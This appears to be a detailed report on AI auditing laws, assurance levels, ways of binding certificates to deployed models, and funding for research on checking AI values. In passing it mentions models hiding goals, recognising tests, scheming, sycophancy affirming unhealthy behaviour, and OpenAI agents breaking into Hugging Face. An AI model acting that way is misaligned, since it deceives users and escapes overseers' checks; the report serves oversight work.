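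The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on its framework and disclosures, describe any significant deviations and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The state can fine a company for violations such as failing to have an audit or breaking its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly reports compliance.

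This is mainly an audit of process and documents. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover, but the company writes the framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, so a cautious company may set itself a harder test than a careless one. The subject matter is also narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An assistant that routinely played down the risk of bleeding would probably fall outside that definition.

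California instead regulated auditors. Its two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, define a covered audit as one that assesses a company's internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft of one of them, SB 813, would instead have covered audits of whether an AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or conducting a covered audit. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires each audit report to state its scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must also file a standard procedure that explains the basis for any claims they make about how accurate, reliable or valid their methods are. Of all these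 schemes, this comes closest to requiring known error rates, but it applies only to auditors who make such claims.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations". The state must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for removing them by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two approved organisations could test the same model differently and reach different verdicts. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a state commission would have written both minimum and advanced audit standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier drafts.

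Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and California does not endorse the auditors or the systems they assess. The first version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and made certification a defence if a model hurt someone. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

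Dropping the legal shield removed one of the main reasons for a developer to volunteer for an audit. But the shield would have made a false pass very valuable to developers, and nobody knew how often the tests would produce one.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade group, opposed both bills because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

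### Changes up to December 2026

Nine days after signing the laws, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside AI companies. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for further laws on 18 November, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers. The texts of the three audit laws do not appear to have changed by December.

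California has also passed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. It is narrower than the other laws, but its subject is closer to how AI systems treat users every day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the team that will enforce it. The state has also started a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 researchers. UA.News' *New York launches independent AI testing program* reports that they will be able to analyse only information that companies make public. They could therefore miss anything that shows up only in a model's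 internal workings or a company's records.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, which is not legally enforceable. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may make refusing an audit more embarrassing for a company, but it does not make audits by different companies' auditors comparable.

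### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have both direct experience of auditing and an interest in more of it.

At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system through its ordinary interface, with its safety filters on and off, and reads some internal documents. The auditor mostly believes what the company says. Level 2 takes months and includes interviewing staff, sampling training records and repeating some of the company's tests. It can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not determined fraud.

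At level 3, auditors would have white-box access to every model and the right to examine any decision, in a relationship lasting several years. At level 4, several independent teams would look for deliberate deception, with surprise inspections and checks for hardware tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to verifying an arms treaty. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000–600,000 for a level 1 audit and $1 million or more for level 2, while the top levels could cost several million dollars a year.

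In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and hoped level 2 would be ready by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 for the leading companies.

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also deal mainly with deception by the company. A level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a developer ran its alignment tests honestly and reported every result, even if the tests couldn't detect a hidden goal. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques would remain a source of doubt at level 3.

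They focus on whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the company's other systems. An auditor might correctly approve the public version of the stroke assistant while the developer supplies one hospital with a customised version that has weaker safeguards. In their view, the hospital could easily be misled even though the auditor said nothing false.

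### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Mainly examines | Standard | Identified system | Qualified assessor | Known error rates | Pass mark | Expiry | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Yes | No, an organisation | Yes | No | Process requirements | Three years | Depends on contract |
| IEEE 7000 | Design process, including people's values | Yes | One project | Not required | No | Process requirements | None | None set |
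| IEEE CertifAIEd | Documents and process | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Criteria for each topic | Set by certifier | Depends on contract |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Documents, process and some behaviour | Yes | Yes | Often the provider | No | Largely the provider's choice | Four or five years for outside certificates | Provider |
| EU Act, general-purpose models | Documents and behaviour | Duties and a voluntary code | Yes | Mostly the developer | No | No common one | No certificate to expire | Developer |
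| Illinois SB 315 | Process and documents | Legal duties and the company's own framework | No, a company | Yes | No | "Substantial" compliance | Yearly audit | Company |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls | Varies | Varies | Yes | Only the basis for any claims | None | None | Auditor can lose registration |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Not enforceable | No, a company | External auditor | None reported | None reported | None reported | None |
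| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | Process, documents and behaviour | Company policies, law and best practice | Systems and the whole company | Yes | No | No common one | When assumptions fail | Loss of accreditation |

The column for error rates has the fewest entries. Legislation can't fill it, because researchers who plant goals in models have only begun to measure how often auditors miss them. The assessor column is fuller because governments and standards bodies already know how to register professionals. This creates a risk that customers will treat a registered auditor's signature as a finding about a model's behaviour. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but AI auditors have no equivalent of accountants' detailed rules on revenue to help them decide what counts as deceiving a patient.

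### Tying a certificate to the model that is running

A certificate helps a patient only if the model they are talking to is the one that was certified. The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in the model's file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The certifier could print the code on the certificate, and anyone with a copy of the weights could check that their copy matches.

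Brundage and colleagues point out that a new filter, a new tool or different instructions can change the risk even if the model stays the same. The certifier should therefore hash these components as well as the weights. However, developers often store weights less precisely to save money, and if the hashes must match exactly, the compressed model would need a new certificate even if it behaved almost identically.

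A hash also doesn't prove which file a distant server is using. The developer could show the hospital the right hash and run a cheaper model. Auditors can check for this by sending the certified and deployed models the same prompts and comparing their answers, a method Brundage and colleagues include in level 2. Suppose the certified model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the deployed one 70%. With 1,000 answers from each, the gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce. But this test would miss a change that affects only answers about patients who refuse their tablets, unless the auditor thought to ask about them.

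Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it has loaded into a protected area and signs the result with the key. That software then checks the hash of the weights. The hospital can verify the signature and refuse to send messages if something has changed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that running language models in this protected mode usually took less than 7% longer.

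The hospital has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the processor. This is a weakness when the developer, whose honesty is in question, owns the building that houses the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers they had physical access to. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running.

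### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input.

A random check can verify an answer with much less computation than repeating the whole calculation. Suppose part of a model applies the same weights to two inputs and produces the outputs (4, 7) and (7, 6). Because this step only multiplies and adds, applying the weights to the sum of the inputs must produce the sum of the outputs, (11, 13). The checker can therefore do one calculation instead of two. Errors in two false outputs could cancel out, so the checker multiplies each input and its output by the same random number before adding. If the random numbers come from a million possibilities,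 false outputs will pass at most one time in a million. The same method works for thousands of inputs at once. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks, and cryptography lets the checker do them without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof is still slow. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved the output of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reports a proof in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model roughly a hundred times smaller. The methods are improving quickly, so these figures may overstate how long proofs take at the end of 2026, but the largest commercial models are probably far bigger than either of these.

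A hospital could choose 1,000 past conversations at random and demand proofs for only those. If each proof took 15 minutes, this would need 250 hours of computing, compared with 250,000 hours for a million conversations, or about 29 machines running all year. If the developer had used a different model in 1% of all conversations, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The developer would have to commit to the weights and record every conversation before it knew which ones the hospital would choose.

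All these methods establish which model ran, whether or not that model is honest. A deceptive assistant still has a valid hash, and a proof can show that its weights produced a particular lie. Certifiers can use these methods to enforce the expiry rule, because a certificate no longer applies once the hash stops matching.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can try several until one passes it. Each extra attempt makes a false pass more likely, as does repeatedly submitting new versions to the same test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that prevent developers from shopping around for auditors, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

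Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, while California requires auditors to avoid any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Both states let the developer pay the auditor, but in Illinois the fee can't depend on the result. SB 813 applies the same condition to verification organisations. An auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

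California's AB 1405 sets weaker limits on auditors joining the companies they audit than an earlier draft did. The draft would have stopped auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it. The final law only forbids an individual from seeking or accepting a job at the company during the audit. A person who worked at the company on the subject of the audit must still wait a year before auditing it.

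Auditors can depend on the companies they audit for more than fees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR investigated their behaviour. The Next Web reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the agents. This doesn't show that METR was lenient, but few outsiders could have paid for such work themselves, and a model may have trouble detecting faults it shares with the agents.

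### Access and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about what auditors see. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor who works for several competitors might also carry ideas from one to another. Privacy and export laws restrict access to some material even when the developer is willing to share it.

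SB 315 gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. It doesn't mention the model's weights or activations, so a developer and an auditor could disagree about whether the audit requires them. The developer can require the auditor to read material on site, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

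These restrictions could make it hard for anyone else to check the auditor's work. They could also conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years. For a single audit to satisfy both states, the developer and auditor would have to agree on a secure place to keep the records.

Companies sometimes give outsiders access to valuable secrets. A company considering buying another may send a "clean team", whose members can see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could also protect secrets by working on monitored computers, or by dividing the audit so that nobody sees everything.

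A secure computing environment should hide the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, because developers who see the questions can train the next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using the protected mode of Nvidia's processors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

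Some developers may still refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal without good reason against the company, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disputes. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing access than by granting it.

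## Who pays for the research, and how much

Governments, charities and AI developers pay for work related to checking AI systems' values, but the checking itself rarely has its own budget. The money usually comes from larger funds for "AI safety" or "alignment", which also cover training models to behave well and containing those that don't.

Funders publish figures for money at different stages. An announced sum is what a funder intends to give, and an awarded sum is what it has promised to particular projects. Researchers then spend the money, often over several years. A funder that has announced £1 million might have awarded £600,000 of it and paid out only £100,000.

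### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is one of the largest funds for independent alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. The project also offered up to £5 million of access to computing power, according to the launch notice quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Private investors were to put venture capital into commercial projects.

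In February 2026, new partners raised the project's funding by £12 million, to over £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. Microsoft also joined, along with the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several private and charitable funders. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences had backed the project from the start.

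The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 projects in eight countries. It therefore funded less than 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those it shortlisted.

It is unclear how much of the £27 million went to the first-round projects. In February, the AI Security Institute and the government both described it as money available for research, and the government promised a second round that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that over £27 million had been awarded in the first round, to "over 60 projects".

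Both descriptions could fit the grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If 60 projects shared £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000. If the total included £5 million of computing, the average cash grant would be about £367,000, and lower still if the institute had kept some funds for a second round. Adding up the individual grants would show which description is correct, but few recipients seem to have published the amounts.

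Most of the money had probably not reached researchers by the end of 2026. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute says it pays grants monthly in arrears, and only after researchers report on agreed milestones. If £27 million of grants began in March 2026 and recipients spent the money evenly over two years, they would have spent about £11 million by the end of December.

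In March, the institute still expected to reopen applications in the summer. By August, it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened since. The institute doesn't appear to have given a reason for the change, though the first round may have used up the money.

### How many projects check values

Announcements describe 11 of the projects, which is enough to estimate roughly how many check the values of AI systems. The AI Security Institute describes three. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, and Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The other two appear in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) and Toulouse School of Economics'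 *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

In the table below, a project counts if it aims to find out what an AI system values, whether those values match what people want, or how well the system reasons about ethics. Projects to build, train or contain a system do not count. "Supporting" means a project would make checks on values more reliable without carrying them out.

| Project | Aim | Checks values? |
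|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Build an AI that tracks how trustworthy its information is and reasons in a way people can inspect | No |
| Mechanism and information design | Use economics to design rules and incentives for AI systems | No |
| Precision optimisation | Make the outcome of training more predictable | No |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together | No |
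| Online fine-tuning | Establish whether corrective training can be trusted to fix misbehaviour after release | No |
| Scaling laws | Study how models learn, using simulated physics data with a known structure | No |
| Rare event risks | Estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to reveal | Supporting |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Describe how training can produce a dangerous system | No |
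| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Find out what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Doubtful |
| Test awareness | Study models' ability to detect that they are being tested | Supporting |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Study misalignment, robustness and trust, judging by the title | No |

None of the 11 clearly counts as verification research. *(Mis)aligned Preferences* might count, because its results could help someone check whether an agent has learned the right preferences, but they might only help to train an agent. Including the two supporting projects would bring the total to two, or three with *(Mis)aligned Preferences*.

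The supporting projects deal with two of the main obstacles to a certificate. Bei Jiang leads the project on rare events at Amii, a Canadian institute, and will use statistical tools that other fields already rely on for such problems (Amii, 2026). One standard tool is to test the riskiest situations more heavily and then correct the results for the oversampling. Suppose an assistant for stroke patients deceives one patient in a million, always from the 1% who refuse their tablets. Its failure rate among them is one in 10,000, which testers could rule out with 30,000 conversations without a deception, instead of the 3 million needed with patients of every kind. But the tester has to know where the failures occur, which may be the hardest part.

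If the 11 projects were typical and all grants were the same size, the Alignment Project would spend at most about £2.5 million of its £27 million on checking values. Including the supporting projects, the figure would be £5–7 million. These estimates are very uncertain. Even a random sample of 11 would have about a 5% chance of including no clear case if 13 of the 60 projects were clear cases. This sample isn't random, because the institute chose three of the projects to show the range of the programme and the others come from funders and institutions that publicised their grants.

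The low number is unsurprising given the fund's purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers both how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Running a system on a locked-down computer could help with the first problem even if no one knows what the system values.

### Charities and joint funds

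Schmidt Sciences also funds research on measuring AI systems. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls for valid tests whose results predict behaviour in real use. It describes many current tests as brittle, highly correlated or easy to train a model to pass.

The charity lists 47 featured projects but doesn't say how much each received. Judging by the titles, two probably check values: one scores the alignment of AI agents, and the other combines moral reasoning with "utility engineering", the name of an earlier study that measured models' preferences. Two more are doubtful, one on morally guided decisions and one on testing for deception and misinformation. The total is therefore two to four projects, or 4–9% of the list. Adding the 11 from the Alignment Project gives two to five out of 58, or 3–9%. The share of the money could be quite different from the share of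 projects.

Several other Schmidt projects would be useful to a certifier. One studies Hawthorne effects in reasoning models, which are changes in behaviour caused by being observed. Another aims for "five nines" of reliability in AI agents, which usually means succeeding 99.999% of the time.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. In 2024, it gave around $12 million to projects on technical alignment and oversight, according to an estimate by the news site Transformer in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a set of grants totaling $16,604,737 for alignment projects that work with deep learning, the method behind modern AI models. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning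 Systems* lists the recipients, who include several interpretability specialists. Those grants may have covered several years, so funding did not necessarily fall between 2022 and 2024. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited further proposals for technical safety research and expected to give about $40 million, so the 2024 figure is probably a poor guide to its current spending.

AI developers also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients got a total of more than $5 million in one round. That total includes money for Apollo Research to build monitors that look for scheming in the outputs of AI agents, which is close to checking values. It also includes money for the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins,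 which has nothing to do with a model's values.

Projects aimed directly at moral reasoning can receive very little funding. *Wise AI* (Klingefjord) describes the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan for models whose moral reasoning could be checked by people, or by weaker models on their behalf. The institute raised $5,550 for it on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The money was for generating training data, so most of the work was on building such a model rather than checking one.

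### Other government money

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with government and private funding, committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, to the Alignment Project. Each of the four Canadian projects gets $165,000 for one year, or $660,000 in total. Extending all four for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than CIFAR has committed, so it may not expect to extend them all. These projects brought the number in CIFAR's AI safety programme to 16.

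The British government also runs the Challenge Fund, which has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and gives £50,000–200,000 to each project. The fund's subjects include cyberattacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. ARIA, the government research agency where Dalrymple worked on guaranteed safe AI, has a much larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes the programme's aim as using AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems. This is verification in the strict sense, but mostly of software and machinery.

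In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI, together with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The White House called for government funding of alignment research in July 2025, a week before the British project began. Neither was specifically for checking AI systems' values.

The clearest case of American public funding for testing ethical behaviour is military. The two of DARPA's ASIMOV contracts with published amounts, CoVar's and Kitware's, total about $11.9 million. The highest estimate for the Alignment Project's funding of work on checking AI values, including supporting projects, is about $10 million. DARPA may therefore have committed more to ethical tests for autonomous weapons than the Alignment Project has to checking the values of any kind of AI, even before counting the other five ASIMOV contracts. Both figures are for money promised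 rather than spent.

### What developers spend

TechCrunch reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's nonprofit arm had funded researchers at Duke University as part of a three-year, $1 million grant for work on "making moral AI". The aim was to train algorithms to predict people's moral judgements in medicine, law and business. Such algorithms could help build an answer key for a moral benchmark.

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is larger but much less specific. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the money lets the fund support more projects but, according to OpenAI, does not affect which projects the fund selects. OpenAI argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, while developers are better placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power.

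Developers' in-house research probably costs far more than any of these grants. Schmidt Sciences says that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Anthropic, for example, ran the auditing game with planted saboteurs itself, and OpenAI staff worked on the study of how models reason about being tested. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI teams for alignment, interpretability, oversight, robustness and preparedness for dangerous capabilities, among others.

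AI companies do not appear to publish what their safety teams spend. If one company employed 50 safety researchers at £500,000 each per year, including computing, it would spend £25 million a year, nearly as much as the Alignment Project has announced in total. The real figure could be several times higher or lower.

Even a company that wanted to publish how much it spends on checking its models' values would find the amount hard to calculate. If engineers test a model for deception, retrain it and test it again, the tests both check its values and guide its training. One company might count all of this work as verification and another only the final test, so their figures would not be comparable.

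### The figures together

The table gives published sums in their original currencies and the stage each had reached. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project at launch | Over £15 million | July 2025 | Announced | AI Security Institute |
| Alignment Project after new partners joined | Over £27 million | February 2026 | Announced, later described as awarded | UK government, AI Security Institute |
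| OpenAI's part of the Alignment Project | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) | February 2026 | Committed | Business Today |
| CIFAR's part of the Alignment Project | C$1 million | February 2026 | Committed, with C$660,000 awarded for the first year | Brooks |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | March 2025 | Announced | Government Technology |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | Announced | Transformer |
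| Open Philanthropy, alignment and oversight | About $12 million | 2024 | Awarded (estimate) | Transformer |
| Open Philanthropy, deep learning projects | $16.6 million | April 2022 | Awarded | Good Ventures |
| AI Safety Fund, one round | More than $5 million | Undated | Awarded | Frontier Model Forum |
| National Science Foundation and partners | $10.9 million | 2023 | Announced | National Science Foundation |
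| ASIMOV, two of seven contracts | About $11.9 million | 2024 | Contract values | Official award notice, Kitware |
| OpenAI's grant to Duke University | $1 million over three years | Reported in 2024 | Awarded | TechCrunch |
| Wise AI | $5,550 | Undated | Raised | Klingefjord |

Adding these figures together would count some money two or three times. Bei Jiang's $165,000 appears in Amii's announcement and is included in CIFAR's $1 million and probably in the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI's contribution could be counted twice because it passes through Renaissance Philanthropy, which is also on the project's list of backers. The 2022 grants on Good Ventures' website are the same grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

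Currency conversion can add further error. Business Today gives the Alignment Project's £27 million as $34 million, but at the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution it would be about $36 million. The $2 million difference is twice the Duke grant.

The figures also cover different periods. The £59 million for Safeguarded AI is for a programme lasting several years, whereas Transformer's $12 million is for grants made in a single year. A fair comparison would use what each funder paid out in the same year, but very few publish that.

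## How research priorities are set and money is directed

A funder with £10 million for checking AI systems' values could spend it on better auditing games, ways to test models that can recognise when they are being evaluated, or panels of patients to decide what counts as deception. Nobody can calculate which would do the most good, so funders rely on judgement from their own staff, expert surveys, consensus statements, or a programme director with the power to change course.

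### Agendas and consensus statements

The AI Security Institute wrote its own list of research questions for the Alignment Project and sorted them by academic discipline. Some topics come with subproblems and recent papers, while others get much less detail. The institute warns applicants that the level of detail mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators had already worked on, not how important a topic is. Applicants may still favour the detailed topics, because it is easier to write a strong proposal when someone has already laid out the open problems. The institute also welcomes ideas that aren't on its list and refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, so applicants to a public fund may end up working on questions chosen by companies whose models need checking.

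In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft consensus statement based on existing research agendas and the government-backed International AI Safety Report. After several rounds of comments, the draft became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the points on which participants broadly agreed. A second meeting in May 2026, with people from 13 countries, led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

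Song and colleagues note that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. They identify three common weaknesses in measurements of AI. A test may reward skill at taking tests, fail to predict behaviour in real use, or fail to capture an abstract concept such as deception. They call for more work on metrology, the science of measurement.

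The 2026 edition has no separate section on metrology and puts more emphasis on models that recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do, so most assessments underestimate the risk. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that GPT-4o was sycophantic enough to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour. The priorities of Bengio and colleagues include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems.

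Both editions conclude that proofs and numerical bounds cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. Both also conclude that scientists don't know what coherent values, if any, these systems have, so in practice alignment research focuses on behaviour. The 2025 edition recommended developing definitions and measures of an AI system's goals. The 2026 edition replaces this with a broader topic, the psychology of models, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether such research will mature enough to be useful for verification.

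Neither edition ranks its topics or suggests how to divide a budget. More than 100 people can agree more easily on an unranked list, because nobody's field is placed last. A topic's inclusion is good evidence that experts take it seriously, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two listed topics.

### A survey that ranked the options

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked experts to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided this research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so.

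Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about research areas. The first, called importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, called tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the average ratings to get a score out of 25, and left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings for either statement.

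The table shows the top area and those closest to checking values.

| Rank out of 76 | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
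| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 19 | Aligning models with a plurality of values | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 21 | Better tests of which values a model encodes | 3.75 | 4.25 | 15.94 |
| 30 | Foundational work on defining values in models | 4.25 | 3.50 | 14.88 |
| 37 | Justifying the choice of values | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |

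Better tests of values ranked only 21st of the 76 areas, but just one area scored higher for tractability. On these figures, a modest grant for such tests could achieve a lot. Their importance score lowered their ranking, perhaps because the definition favours topics that people associate with a single disaster. An assistant that slightly misleads a great many patients could also cause 100 deaths, but those deaths would be harder to notice or to trace to the assistant.

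The exact ranks mean little because only four people rated each of the five areas with "values" in its name. If one of them had rated the importance of better tests of values one point higher or lower, that area would have tied for 15th or 29th place, respectively. Formal verification had 11 ratings, so its low score is somewhat more reliable. Respondents disagreed most about a related area, building AI systems whose design makes them verifiable.

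All five areas in the ethics category, including frameworks for ethical decisions, had too few ratings to be ranked, and so did auditing mechanisms. A funder who read only the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low score. Respondents began by choosing the categories they knew, and most of those who gave their background worked in machine learning or computer science.

The invitations went mainly to researchers who had written important papers in each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own field. Differences in rank may partly reflect how enthusiastic researchers are about their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous, and they advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They also suggested updating the survey continuously, but no new edition appears to have been published by late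 2026.

### ARIA changes course

A programme director can act on a new judgement much faster than people can reach one through a survey or a conference. The clearest example is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started at ARIA. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

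As part of its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the programme's gatekeeper needed. According to the programme's funding page, a first phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before those proposals were due.

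Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the award was meant to produce would now arrive "by default", and that he would probably have rejected every proposal. When he mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

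This was a reasonable use of the evidence, since there is little point in paying £18 million for something others are about to build. But AI companies were going to supply only the capability. The award would also have supported a non-profit with strict governance and security requirements, and the trend in model performance gave no reason to expect one to appear by default. The sudden decision also hurt the teams, which had spent months on proposals that nobody would now fund. Future applicants may be more cautious about joining a competition that the agency can cancel.

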